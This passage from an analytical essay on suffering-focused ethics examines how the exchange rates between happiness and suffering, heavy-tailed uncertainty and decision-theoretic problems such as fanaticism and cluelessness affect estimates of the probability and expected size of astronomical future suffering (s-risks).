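Giving suffering a finite extra weight fits two common judgements. Intense pain seems worse than equally intense pleasure is good, as the philosopher G. E. Moore thought, and the smell of a rose can make up for a pricked thumb. But a finite weight only delays the astronomical atrocity. If k is a billion, the first five steps of the offer make the world worse. The sixth creates 64 tortured beings and more than a billion happy ones for each of them, so it and every later step make the world better.

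Ord's other objection is that the weight, k, may have no meaning. If the scale measures how morally good or bad an experience is, a unit of suffering and a unit of happiness balance by definition, so k has to be 1. If it measures contribution to a person's wellbeing, a k above 1 again implies that some trades are bad even though they benefit everyone. Vinding suggests measuring felt intensity instead. One can then hold that suffering harms a person more than equally intense happiness benefits them, and Ord's 5-for-10 trade, measured by intensity, might not be in anyone's interest. This makes the weighted view coherent if the intensities of pleasure and pain are comparable. Vinding adds that giving them equal weight also requires a common scale.

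These arguments give no reason to prefer a ratio of 10 units of happiness per unit of suffering over a ratio of 100. Surveys could at least show how much weight people give to each. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* cites 2022 research by Caviola and colleagues as finding that people tend to give suffering significantly more weight than happiness, especially when they judge possible worlds, but the reply does not give a ratio.

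The philosopher Thomas Metzinger asked students at random moments whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time, according to *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2023). Metzinger presents this as a pilot study without statistical significance. It also doesn't yield an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, since a student might decline to relive a moment because it was dull.

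### Lexical priority and the sequence argument

Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a city whose people live wonderful lives on the condition that one child stays locked in a basement in misery. Vinding uses it to ask in what sense their happiness could outweigh the child's suffering, since none of it reaches the child. He also thinks that mild discomfort and agony differ in kind. If so, it is natural to conclude that no number of happy citizens could outweigh the child's suffering.

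The version that gives priority to all suffering is the easiest to attack. Ord describes a utopia in which someone pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. This version would require reducing everyone to a life of muzak and potatoes if that were the only way to avoid the prick. Vinding replies that the example is forceful because it starts in the utopia, so people seem to lose something. He would start with an empty world and ask whether to create blissful people, one of whom has a moment of pain, or people who are perfectly content and never troubled by anything. The second choice looks less absurd in this framing, though many would still choose the first.

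In an older objection, the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that anyone who cares only about minimising suffering should want to destroy the world. Vinding notes that people can prioritise reducing suffering and also accept a rule against killing. That answers the objection for anyone who accepts the rule for other reasons, but it does not change the judgement that an empty world would be better.

Views with a threshold avoid the problem of the thorn. Against them, Ord uses what philosophers call a sequence argument:

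1. Arrange kinds of suffering in a long series from extreme agony to a pinprick, so that neighbours differ by a barely noticeable amount.
2. A million people suffering at one level is only finitely many times as bad as a million suffering at the next level down.
3. Multiplying all the steps together, a million people in agony is only finitely many times as bad as a million pinpricks, and therefore as one pinprick.
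4. Some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, outweighs one pinprick.
5. If more happiness can always add more value, some larger amount outweighs a million people in agony.

To keep the threshold, a person has to reject one of these steps. The essay *Against Negative Utilitarianism* illustrates the difficulty with scalding water that gradually cools until it is merely unpleasant. At some point, the pain would have to change from one that no amount of milder pain can outweigh to one that enough milder pain can outweigh.

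Vinding replies that the argument assumes that real numbers can represent value and be added up, which lexical views deny. He quotes Knutsson, who says one can hold that some suffering is worse than any number of lesser harms without calling it infinitely worse. But the argument also works without numbers. If, at every step, enough cases of the slightly milder suffering are worse than one case of the slightly stronger, then enough pinpricks are worse than agony, provided that "worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Vinding's other reply, that a lexical view doesn't need a sharp threshold, is more promising because it may be indeterminate which step fails, just as it is indeterminate which lost hair makes someone bald.

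Knutsson's other way to avoid the conclusion is to let additional happiness count for less and less. If the first unit is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2, so no amount of happiness outweighs an agony with a disvalue of 3. This rejects step 5. It also means that a new happy life in a large civilisation adds almost nothing, however good it is for the person living it. If additional suffering doesn't count for less in the same way, any civilisation with a fixed share of miserable people becomes net negative once it is large enough.

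Even if the sequence argument works, it shows only that the exchange rate is finite. Suppose there are 100 steps and each makes suffering ten times as bad. One person's agony is then as bad as 10¹⁰⁰ pinpricks, and if one happy year outweighs one pinprick, it takes 10¹⁰⁰ happy years to outweigh the agony. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives of 100 years each come to only 10⁶⁰ years, so no achievable future could outweigh it. If each step only doubles the badness, about 10³⁰ happy years are enough. Someone who gives up lexical priority because of the argument might still judge every realistic future the same way.

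### If creating happy beings has no positive value

A person can value the happiness of those who exist without seeing any reason to create more happy beings. Vinding used to think that failing to create a happy life was as bad as ending one, because both leave less happiness in the world. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering, frustrated wishes and unfinished projects it involves, none of which affect someone who never exists. Creating a miserable being is different from failing to create a happy one, because it results in someone suffering.

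On one view, creating a happy being adds almost no value, but creating a miserable one is bad. Almost everyone in a vast future would be a new being, so on this view 10²⁰ blissful lives would add next to nothing to the future's value, while a single miserable life would make it worse. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* counts additional happy beings as good, and much of its optimism depends on this.

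*Comparing repugnant conclusions*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering, describes a case that is hard for views that give happiness no positive value to handle. It compares a huge population of extremely happy lives, each with one slight flaw, with a much smaller population in hell. With invented numbers, 10¹⁵ happy lives with a flaw of 0.001 units each contain 10¹² units of bad, while a billion lives in hell at 100 units each contain 10¹¹. Anyone who counts only the bads and adds them up has to prefer the hell. Treating extreme suffering as worse than any number of slight flaws avoids this result, but the sequence argument then applies.

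### The break-even rate

The exchange rate at which the future's expected value is exactly zero follows from four numbers. Let q be the probability of a flourishing future and Y the amount of happiness in it, and let p be the probability of a future of suffering and X the amount of suffering in it. If everything else is worth nothing, the expected value is

qY − kpX

Setting this to zero gives

k = (q × Y) / (p × X)

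With q at 50%, p at 1% and equal sizes, k is 0.50 / 0.01 = 50. A person should judge the expected value positive if they think one unit of suffering counts for fewer than 50 units of happiness, and negative if they think it counts for more. The table keeps q at 50% and varies the other inputs.

| Probability of a future of suffering (p) | X is a hundredth of Y | X equals Y | X is 100 times Y |
|---|---|---|---|
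| 0.1% | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 500 | 5 | 0.05 |

The physical ratio affects the break-even rate through X and Y. If both futures spend the same energy on producing experiences and H = D in Shulman's sense, X equals Y. If a joule can produce 100 times as much suffering as happiness, the break-even rate in the 1% row is 0.5, and even someone who weighs the two equally should expect a net-negative result. The rate also depends on how much the inhabitants optimise. Gloor expects most of the suffering in futures near a well-aligned AI to be accidental and far below the possible maximum, which would make X smaller than Y and raise the break-even rate.

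The formula leaves out the suffering in flourishing futures. If they contain r units of suffering for each unit of happiness, the rate becomes

k = qY / (pX + rqY)

With p at 1%, q at 50% and equal sizes, an r of 1% lowers the break-even rate from 50 to about 33, and an r of 10% lowers it to about 8. However small p is, the rate can't exceed 1/r. So for someone with a k of 1,000, reducing p can make the expected value positive only if they expect flourishing futures to contain less than one unit of suffering per 1,000 units of happiness.

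A published probability of a net-negative future can't simply stand in for p, because it already depends on an exchange rate between happiness and suffering. Stafforini's 10% seems to imply a break-even rate of 9 if the other 90% of futures are flourishing and of equal size, but he needed an exchange rate to decide which futures were net negative.

Someone who gives lexical priority to agony has no break-even rate, because any chance of agony outweighs any amount of happiness. The rate is close to zero for someone who sees no value in creating happy beings, because Y is then close to zero.

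### Whether a natural unit exists

These comparisons assume that units of happiness and suffering are in some sense the same size. Knutsson compares asking whether pleasure and pain are equally energy-efficient to asking whether a joule can produce more "fearons" of fear or "pridons" of pride, which can't be answered until someone defines those units.

One proposal is to use the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a being can detect, as the unit. Knutsson doubts that this would measure what matters, because a mind engineered to detect a huge number of tiny differences could score higher than a human in agony without suffering especially badly. He also finds it unclear what a just noticeable difference would be for a fish, let alone for hardware that nobody has built.

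Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain can be measured on a common scale. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that they are opposite sides of a single dimension. Shriver, in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*, draws on neuroscience to argue that they are two types of experience. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes an Epicurean view on which the absence of pain is the limit of pleasure, so no pleasure could match the worst suffering. Even a shared scale of intensity wouldn't settle how much pleasure outweighs a given pain, because it doesn't determine how much each intensity matters.

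Without a natural unit, "k = 50" means nothing until someone says what is being traded. If an hour of migraine takes 20 hours of a favourite concert to outweigh, k is 20 when both units are hours, and 1,200 when the unit of happiness is a minute of the concert. A forecaster could instead name the experiences and report a range of rates that seem reasonable. Suppose the range runs from 1 to 1,000, with these invented futures:

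| Probability | Happiness per unit of suffering | Net negative? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | At every rate in the range |
| 20% | 50 | At some rates |
| 78% | 5,000 | At none |

The probability of a net-negative future is then between 2% and 22%, and better forecasts could not narrow it to one number while the middle future remains possible. If the forecaster also thinks lexical priority might be right, 22% is no longer the upper limit, because the 78% of futures that looked safely positive might also be net-negative if they contain any agony.

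## Why the estimates differ by orders of magnitude

Two people can use the same formula for expected suffering, make no unusual assumptions, and still get totals that differ by a factor of more than a billion trillion. The table shows values from two hypothetical estimators for one possible future, in which digital minds settle space. The totals are in years of the worst human suffering.

| Factor | Optimist | Pessimist | Ratio |
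|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this future | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Minds alive at a time | 10²³ | 10³⁴ | 10¹¹ |
| Share who suffer severely | 1 in a million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Intensity (worst human suffering = 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Duration in years | 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Moral weight, including the chance of sentience | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| **Expected suffering** | **10¹⁹** | **2.5 × 10⁴⁰** | **2.5 × 10²¹** |

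The populations are Newberry's estimates of how many digital minds the Solar System and the Milky Way could support, and the difference between them accounts for 11 of the 21 orders of magnitude between the totals. The share who suffer accounts for four, duration for three, moral weight for two, and the probability of the future for less than one. If the two estimators agreed on that probability, the pessimist's total would still be 5 × 10²⁰ times the optimist's. If they agreed only on population, it would be 25 billion times the optimist's. The published probabilities of a net-negative future all lie between 1% and 50%, so differences among them could explain only a small part of a gap like this.

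The optimist's total is not small either. It equals everyone alive today suffering at the worst intensity for more than a billion years.

The optimist's estimate is also probably too low on the optimist's own assumptions, because a small chance of a much larger population can account for most of the expected total. If the optimist accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the minds fill the galaxy, the expected total rises 100,000-fold, even though the best guess stays the same.

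### Multiplying distributions instead of best guesses

The same problem affects estimates of how many alien civilisations exist, which also multiply several uncertain factors. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a toy example in which the probability that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives a probability of one in a billion, or 100 inhabited stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But in simulations that draw each factor at random from its range, about 21% of galaxies are empty.

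The average number of inhabited stars is 100 in both calculations because the factors are independent, but the median in the simulation is only about 9. So even when multiplying averages gives the right expected value, it doesn't give the probability of passing a threshold, which an s-risk estimate needs. Multiplying medians can get the expected value wrong too.

Sandberg and colleagues also recombined published guesses for each factor at random. The resulting distribution has a median of 100 detectable civilisations in our galaxy and a mean of 53 million. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates applies the approach to AI catastrophe and argues that the spread around a central estimate matters at least as much as the estimate.

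titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. If the size of future suffering is lognormal with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true amount is within a factor of 1,000 of the median, and a 2.3% chance that it is more than a million times the median. The outcomes in that 2.3% alone add at least 23,000 times the median to the mean.

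To get the exact mean, we convert the standard deviation to natural logarithms, which gives σ = 3 × ln 10 ≈ 6.9. Then

mean / median = e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁰

| Standard deviation in orders of magnitude | Mean divided by median | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 14 | 49% |
| 2 | 40,000 | 99% |
| 3 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | Over 99.999% |

Two people can therefore agree on the median and still disagree greatly about the expected total. If both put the median at 10²⁰ units, but one has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude and the other three, their expected totals are about 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10³⁰ units.

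Uncertainty of three orders of magnitude is plausible, since multiplying six factors with independent errors, each typically a factor of 17, is enough to produce it. If the errors all go the same way, the standard deviation is about seven orders of magnitude. As an example of overlooking such correlations, titotal cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver later accepted that this was far too low. He probably ignored how much success at one stage raised the chance of success at the next.

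A lognormal distribution gives some probability to arbitrarily large amounts of suffering, even though the reachable stars have limited energy. When the standard deviation is three orders of magnitude, half of the mean comes from outcomes that are at least 5 × 10²⁰ times as bad as the median and have a combined probability of about one in 400 billion. These outcomes may be physically impossible. If we cap outcomes at a million times the median and move all the probability above the cap down to it, the mean falls from 20 billion to about 33,000 times the median. It is therefore hard to interpret an expected total without knowing the largest amount of suffering considered possible.

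Some distributions have tails so heavy that the mean doesn't exist. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a model in which civilisation spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may die out or start new ones. If clusters start new ones as often as they die out, an outcome 100 times as large is only about ten times less likely. Each such step up in size therefore adds more to the expected total than the last, and the total grows without limit. The expected amount of suffering would be infinite, and the expected value of the future, which also counts happiness, would be undefined.

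Wilkinson argues that we don't know that growth must eventually stop, and that any probability above zero for the model is enough to cause the problem. Estimators can avoid the problem by imposing a limit, but their answer then depends on the limit. In this model, raising the limit by 20 orders of magnitude raises expected suffering by about ten orders of magnitude.

### Whether the worst outcomes dominate

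*Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (Baumann, 2021) offers several ways to make its title question precise. One is to ask whether the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than half of expected suffering. For a lognormal distribution, they do if the standard deviation is above about one order of magnitude. Another is to use the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every outcome contains the same amount, to 1, when one outcome contains everything. Baumann suggests 0.75 as the threshold above which extreme outcomes dominate.

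Deaths in war and damage from natural disasters both follow heavy-tailed distributions, which gives some reason to expect the same of future suffering. Most futures also contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so others could be many orders of magnitude worse. Researchers have described specific ways such futures could come about, such as threats being carried out.

Baumann nevertheless thinks the case is only moderately strong. Stories about extreme wars are easy to invent too, and large-scale threats seem very unlikely to be carried out. The suffering that people cause today may also come from several large sources, including factory farming, industrial fishing and insect farming, with none clearly dominant.

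Some of the spread also comes from factors people can't influence, such as the size of the universe. If the universe could be either small or ten billion times larger, the worst outcomes will all be in the large universe, whatever people do. Baumann therefore prefers to compare states that civilisation might settle into, such as cooperation or constant conflict, and to average over the unknown size of the universe within each. He doubts that expected suffering differs between these states by more than about six orders of magnitude.

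That range is still wide enough for the worst cases to dominate expected suffering. If the differences are lognormal and six orders of magnitude cover 95% of the probability, the worst 1% of states contain about 88% of expected suffering. If six orders cover 99.7%, the worst 1% contain about half. Baumann's doubts about the range therefore support his moderate conclusion only if almost none of the probability lies outside it.

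A better argument against the claim that extreme outcomes dominate expected suffering is that many groups may share control of the future. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this possibility to argue that the value of the future needn't fall into one of two clusters. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single ruler of the galaxy is cruel, and that only cruel rulers cause suffering. The worst 1% of outcomes then account for all expected suffering. If 100 independent groups each control a hundredth of the galaxy and each has a 1% chance of being cruel, expected suffering is the same, but the worst 1% of outcomes account for only about 4% of it. So whether extreme outcomes dominate depends partly on how concentrated power becomes.

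Data from smaller disasters can't settle which estimate is right. Researchers fitted a power law to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and titotal extrapolated it to the whole human population. The result was a 3 in a billion chance that an attack causes extinction within 50 years. But the death tolls spanned three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covered another seven. If the true distribution curves slightly below the power law, the chance could be at least 1,000 times lower.

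Even if the worst outcomes dominate, they may have little in common. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, Vinding observes that the richest 1% of Americans held 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they were millions of people who had made their money in many industries. Similarly, 135 words make up half the text in one large collection of American English. They are only 0.27% of the vocabulary, but preventing 135 separate sources of suffering would still be a broad task.

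Vinding's examples are less extreme than some of the distributions above. A lognormal distribution in which the top 1% hold 35% of the total has a standard deviation of only about 0.8 orders of magnitude. But his point about variety doesn't depend on how extreme the distribution is. He also warns that the worst source of future suffering may be one that nobody has thought of, so a very narrow focus could easily miss it.

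### Suffering that human civilisation might prevent

Most estimates of s-risks concern the suffering that a civilisation from Earth could cause. In *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* (Center for Reducing Suffering), Vinding argues that such a civilisation could also prevent vast suffering, mainly by settling regions that crueller aliens would otherwise have taken. The distribution of its effects would therefore have two long tails, though he expects it to cause more suffering than it prevents.

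The essay assumes we don't know how humans compare with aliens. If N civilisations cause a total of S suffering, and humanity is like a random one of them, it causes S/N in expectation. But that average doesn't show how far a single civilisation might be from it. For example, people on average add to animal suffering by eating meat, although some people prevent far more suffering through campaigning than they cause.

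Finnveden, quoted by Vinding, estimates that aliens would on average have taken 95% of the reachable universe before settlers from Earth arrived, and that they would eventually take about 70% of the rest if nobody from Earth did. These estimates depend on the self-indication assumption, a principle that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Suppose there are 100 regions and aliens cause one unit of suffering in each that they settle. Without settlers from Earth, the total is 95 + 3.5 = 98.5 units. With them, it depends on how much suffering the settlers cause in their five regions:

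| Suffering per region settled from Earth | Total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.5 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 105 |

Settlement reduces suffering only if the settlers cause less than 70% as much per region as the aliens. Even then, a small chance that there are no aliens can reverse the result. Settlers who cause 0.5 units per region prevent one unit if aliens exist, but if they are alone, they can take all 100 regions and add 50 units. Settlement then increases expected suffering unless the chance of being alone is below about 2%. Sandberg and colleagues recombine published guesses and get a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe, though the self-indication assumption would lower that estimate.

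Work that makes human survival more likely could therefore greatly reduce suffering or greatly increase it, because the surviving civilisation might displace crueller aliens or might cause an s-risk itself. Vinding thinks better values and more cooperation would help in both cases, by making settlers from Earth less likely to cause vast suffering and more likely to be better than any aliens they displace.

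### When larger populations have worse lives

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, models the future's value as a sum over periods of time:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

Here P(t) is the probability that civilisation survives to period t, N(t) is the expected number of beings alive then if it does, and Q(t) is the expected average value of their lives in that period. Q(t) can be negative. Someone interested only in suffering could replace it with average suffering per being.

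The model separates risks that people often group together. Extinction lowers P, a failure to settle space lowers N, and a lasting tyranny lowers Q. But multiplying N by Q only works if the population and the average value of a life are independent across possible futures. The table shows what can happen if they aren't. It covers one century with an 80% chance of survival and equal chances of a small population (10¹⁰) and a large one (10¹³).

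| Average value of a life if the population is small | If it is large | V if we assume independence | Correct V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 1.8 × 10¹² | −4 × 10¹¹ |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹² |

The model gives the same positive answer for both rows because they have the same expected population and the same expected average value. But the correct answer is negative if the large population has the worse lives, and more than twice the model's answer if it has the better lives. Two estimators could therefore agree on both expected values and still disagree about whether the future is good.

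Sittler discusses why the assumption might fail. Large populations need advanced technology, and those who control it can probably make their own lives very good. If most beings share that control, larger populations should have better lives. Those in control could also usually end their lives or choose not to have descendants if life became unbearable. Beings whose lives are bad on balance would therefore mostly be powerless.

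The present world gives some reason to worry that powerless beings could greatly outnumber those in control. Besides slaughtering land animals, people kill about 80 billion farmed fish a year and catch one to three trillion wild ones, according to estimates Sittler cites. If future economies also create many powerless beings for each one in control, the largest populations could have the worst average lives. For that to happen, those in control would have to be selfish, and letting the others suffer would have to be economically efficient.

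Survival and population may be related too. If distant colonies can't all perish in the same disaster, the most populous futures also last longest. Treating survival and population as independent then underestimates how many beings will ever live, whether they are happy or miserable.

### What people disagree about

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A similar division is useful for s-risk estimates, with an added category for selection and bias among the people who make them.

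Some differences disappear when people estimate the probability of the same thing. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has so far, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself. Someone who calls both "s-risks" could quote the organisation as support for either a high or a low probability. Careful wording would clear this up, but it may not remove much of the gap. Most of the difference between Tomasik's and Stafforini's answers remained after they agreed on what the question meant.

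Factual disagreements cause most of the gap between the two invented estimators' figures, and evidence could narrow some of these disagreements within decades. Engineers may learn how much computing power human-like minds need, and economists can observe which kinds of AI systems companies run in large numbers. Experiments can show how often AI systems carry out threats when doing so harms their own interests. Better searches for alien life would help us estimate what happens if nobody from Earth settles space. But we may not learn whether civilisation will fill the galaxy, or who will control it, until it is too late to change the outcome. The answers determine population and duration, which account for 14 of the 21 orders of magnitude between the estimates.

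Arguments alone may not make people's estimates converge. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and skilled general forecasters discuss threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists began more pessimistic, and neither group changed the other's views much. It may be more productive to identify the beliefs behind such disagreements, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* tried to do with 22 people who disagreed about AI.

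Estimates can differ as much because of values as because of facts. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* considers the view that the badness of suffering grows faster than its intensity. One mind might suffer at intensity 1 and a million minds at intensity 0.01. If badness is proportional to intensity, the million minds' total suffering is 10,000 times as bad as the single mind's. If it is proportional to the fourth power of intensity, the single mind's suffering is 100 times as bad as the million minds' total. The comparison changes by a factor of a million, though the facts are the same. Measurements could establish the intensities, but not which power to use.

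The way a question is asked can also change the answer enormously. titotal describes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity goes extinct by 2100. In a follow-up, they saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. The published credences about net-negative futures are percentages, so some might be much lower in another format. People who have thought about a question for years are probably less suggestible, but the published lists don't show how much less.

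Trying to seem humble can also raise estimates. In an example from the same essay, someone who knows little about volcanoes wants to avoid sounding overconfident, so they give a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Biases could also make people too optimistic about future lives. Vinding cites evidence that people remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and overrate how well their own lives are going.

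Selection is harder to correct. People who think s-risks are negligible have little reason to publish a number, and those who publish often know each other's work. titotal describes how one prominent thinker's guess of 5% can become the moderate position in a community because others treat it as a starting point. Agreement within that community is then weak evidence that the number is right. Surveys could reduce these problems by inviting people at random without mentioning suffering, hiding earlier answers, and asking half the respondents for percentages and half for odds.

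## Whether such uncertain probabilities can guide priorities

People who work on preventing s-risks, rather than on present-day poverty or animal welfare, usually defend this choice with an argument from expected value. It has four premises:

1. An s-risk would contain so much suffering that preventing one would matter more than almost anything else people can do.
2. The probability of an s-risk is not negligible.
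3. People alive today can change that probability, and can tell which actions lower it.
4. People who are unsure what their actions will lead to should choose the one with the best expected value.

The premise about the size of the stakes is the least controversial of the four. Even the more optimistic of the two invented estimates compared earlier came to 10¹⁹ years of the worst human suffering. The other three face more serious objections.

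### Tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes

Maximizing expected value can lead to absurd choices when a small probability is multiplied by a huge outcome. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for $100 and promises to return tomorrow with an enormous sum. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger is honest, handing over the money has positive expected value whenever the promised sum exceeds $100 trillion. Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable, but that works only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promised sum rises, which isn't guaranteed.

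The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* grants that this may seem the only sane way to avoid the mugging while keeping expected values, but adds that any particular threshold feels arbitrary. The rule also depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. An s-risk with a probability of one in 1,000 passes a threshold of one in a million. If someone splits it into 10,000 equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of one in ten million, and applying the rule to each would mean ignoring them all.

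Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the willingness to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decide a choice. His argument resembles the sequence argument against lexical priority. It starts with a certain benefit, then cuts the probability by 1% and makes the benefit ten times as large. This seems to be an improvement, and so does each repetition. After 2,000 steps, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion, but the benefit is 10²⁰⁰⁰ times as large. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, this long shot is better than the certain benefit. Anyone who disagrees has to say that at some point no increase in the benefit, however large, can make up for a 1% cut in its probability. That is hard to accept, but many people will find it easier than accepting that they should pay the mugger.

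The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that s-risks are not improbable enough to raise this problem. It points out that they could happen in many separate ways, and also cites past mass suffering, new technology and the possible size of future populations.

If there are ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is almost 5%. But if each has a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is only one in 100 million, so the number of routes matters much less than how likely each one is. The actual routes also aren't fully independent, since several require space settlement. The historical precedents are better evidence that the total isn't minuscule. They show that people can cause vast suffering without intending to, so an s-risk could arise from the same motives on a larger scale.

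### The change an action makes

Even if an s-risk is fairly likely, one person's effect on its probability may be tiny. Suppose it has a 5% chance of happening and a donation lowers that chance by one in a trillion. The donation's expected benefit is a trillionth of the suffering at stake, and it would be the same if the donation lowered the chance by the same amount from 50%.

Tarsney estimated how much $1 million might raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The money would pay for about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in that time. If all that work could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, the $1 million would raise it by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this almost certainly far too low. Another published guess, that $100 billion could cut extinction risk by one percentage point, implies 10⁻⁷ per million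 dollars, five million times as much.

Whether a threshold rules out such small changes depends on what it applies to. If people ignore outcomes with a probability below one in a million, they still count a 5% s-risk, and the donation can still be worthwhile. If they ignore changes in probability below one in a million, they give the donation no weight. The Center for Reducing Suffering's reply is therefore enough only for people who apply the threshold to outcomes.

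Applying the rule to changes in probability has an odd result, though. If a billion people each made the donation, they would together lower the probability of the s-risk by 0.1 percentage points, yet the rule implies that none of them should donate.

### How quickly an action's effects fade

The argument also requires effects that last. In Tarsney's model, an action makes it slightly more likely that the world will be in some good state a thousand years from now, such as humanity still existing. The difference lasts until an event cancels it. A later catastrophe could kill the people whom the action saved. If humanity had instead died out, aliens or another intelligent species from Earth could eventually have taken its place. With r such events per year on average, the chance that the difference remains after t years is e^(−rt), and the action's expected value is

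p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the change in probability that the action causes, and V(t) is the value at stake per year at time t. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, V(t) eventually grows roughly as the cube of time. Exponential decay eventually outweighs this growth, but the total can become enormous first.

Tarsney compares spending $1 million on preventing extinction with spending it on public health, where it would add about 10,000 healthy years of life. The assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to long-term work, with p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and only 300 million people per star. The table gives the value of preventing extinction relative to a value of 1 for public health.

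| Cancelling events per year (r) | Average wait for the first | Value if people settle space | Value if they never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle space, preventing extinction is better when cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years (a yearly rate, r, below about 0.000135). If they stay in the Solar System, these events have to happen less than about once every 83 million years.

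Nobody knows the rate of fading, r, but even a small chance that it is very low can decide whether preventing extinction is worth more than public health. Tarsney assigns a probability of at least one in 1,000 to space settlement and, if it happens, at least one in 1,000 to r being one in a million or less. These estimates make preventing extinction at least 47 times as valuable as public health. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that settlers will use whole stars to power simulated minds, the figure rises to about 160 billion. But most of the value may then come from a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Uncertainty about fading therefore supports long-term work mainly for people who are willing to let such tiny probabilities set their priorities, a position close to what philosophers call fanaticism.

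This matters even more for s-risks, because many proposals for preventing them aim to improve values or institutions. Tarsney suspects that such improvements fade faster than the difference between survival and extinction, because later generations can undo them or would have made them anyway. In the table, raising r from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 makes the action about 10,000 times less valuable. A civilisation might also last a very long time while alternating between good and bad conditions, in which case ensuring its survival would have a permanent effect that isn't necessarily good.

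One reply to the objection that effects fade is to look for states that maintain themselves. Greaves and MacAskill emphasise extinction and the values of a dominant AI as examples. If an AI enforced one set of rules for a billion years, which would be a case of lock-in, anyone who influenced those rules beforehand could have an effect that hardly faded. This reply is good if lock-in is likely and people can influence it. But lock-in also makes mistakes permanent, so it becomes more important to know whether an action makes the locked-in values better or worse.

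### When nobody can tell whether an action helps

Greaves distinguishes simple from complex cluelessness. Posting a letter today rather than tomorrow may change who meets whom, which children are born and eventually the course of history. This is simple cluelessness, because there is no more reason to expect a disaster from one choice than from the other, so the possibilities balance out in expectation. In complex cluelessness, there are particular reasons to expect good effects and particular reasons to expect bad ones, but no evident way to weigh them against each other.

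Alignment research may be such a case, since it could make both aligned AI and near misses more likely. Suppose a grant lowers the probability of indifferent AI by one in a million. With the invented risks used earlier (10% for an indifferent AI, 40% for a near miss and 5% for an aligned one), the grant's effect depends on how much of that probability shifts to near misses.

| Share that goes to near misses | Change in the probability of an s-risk |
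|---|---|
| 5% | −32.5 in a billion |
| 10% | −15 in a billion |
| 20% | +20 in a billion |
| 30% | +55 in a billion |

A donor who thinks every share between 5% and 30% is equally likely expects 17.5% on average. On that estimate, the grant raises the probability by about 11 in a billion, so the donor should refuse it. A donor who thinks the lower shares are more likely, and expects 10% on average, should fund it.

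A third person might say that the evidence supports no estimate more precise than a range from 5% to 30%, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Under a common rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it does better on every probability in the range. This person therefore can't say whether making the grant is better or worse than refusing it. Even if the grant also lowered the probability by another 5 in a billion for certain, the range of its possible effects would run from −37.5 to +50 and still include zero.

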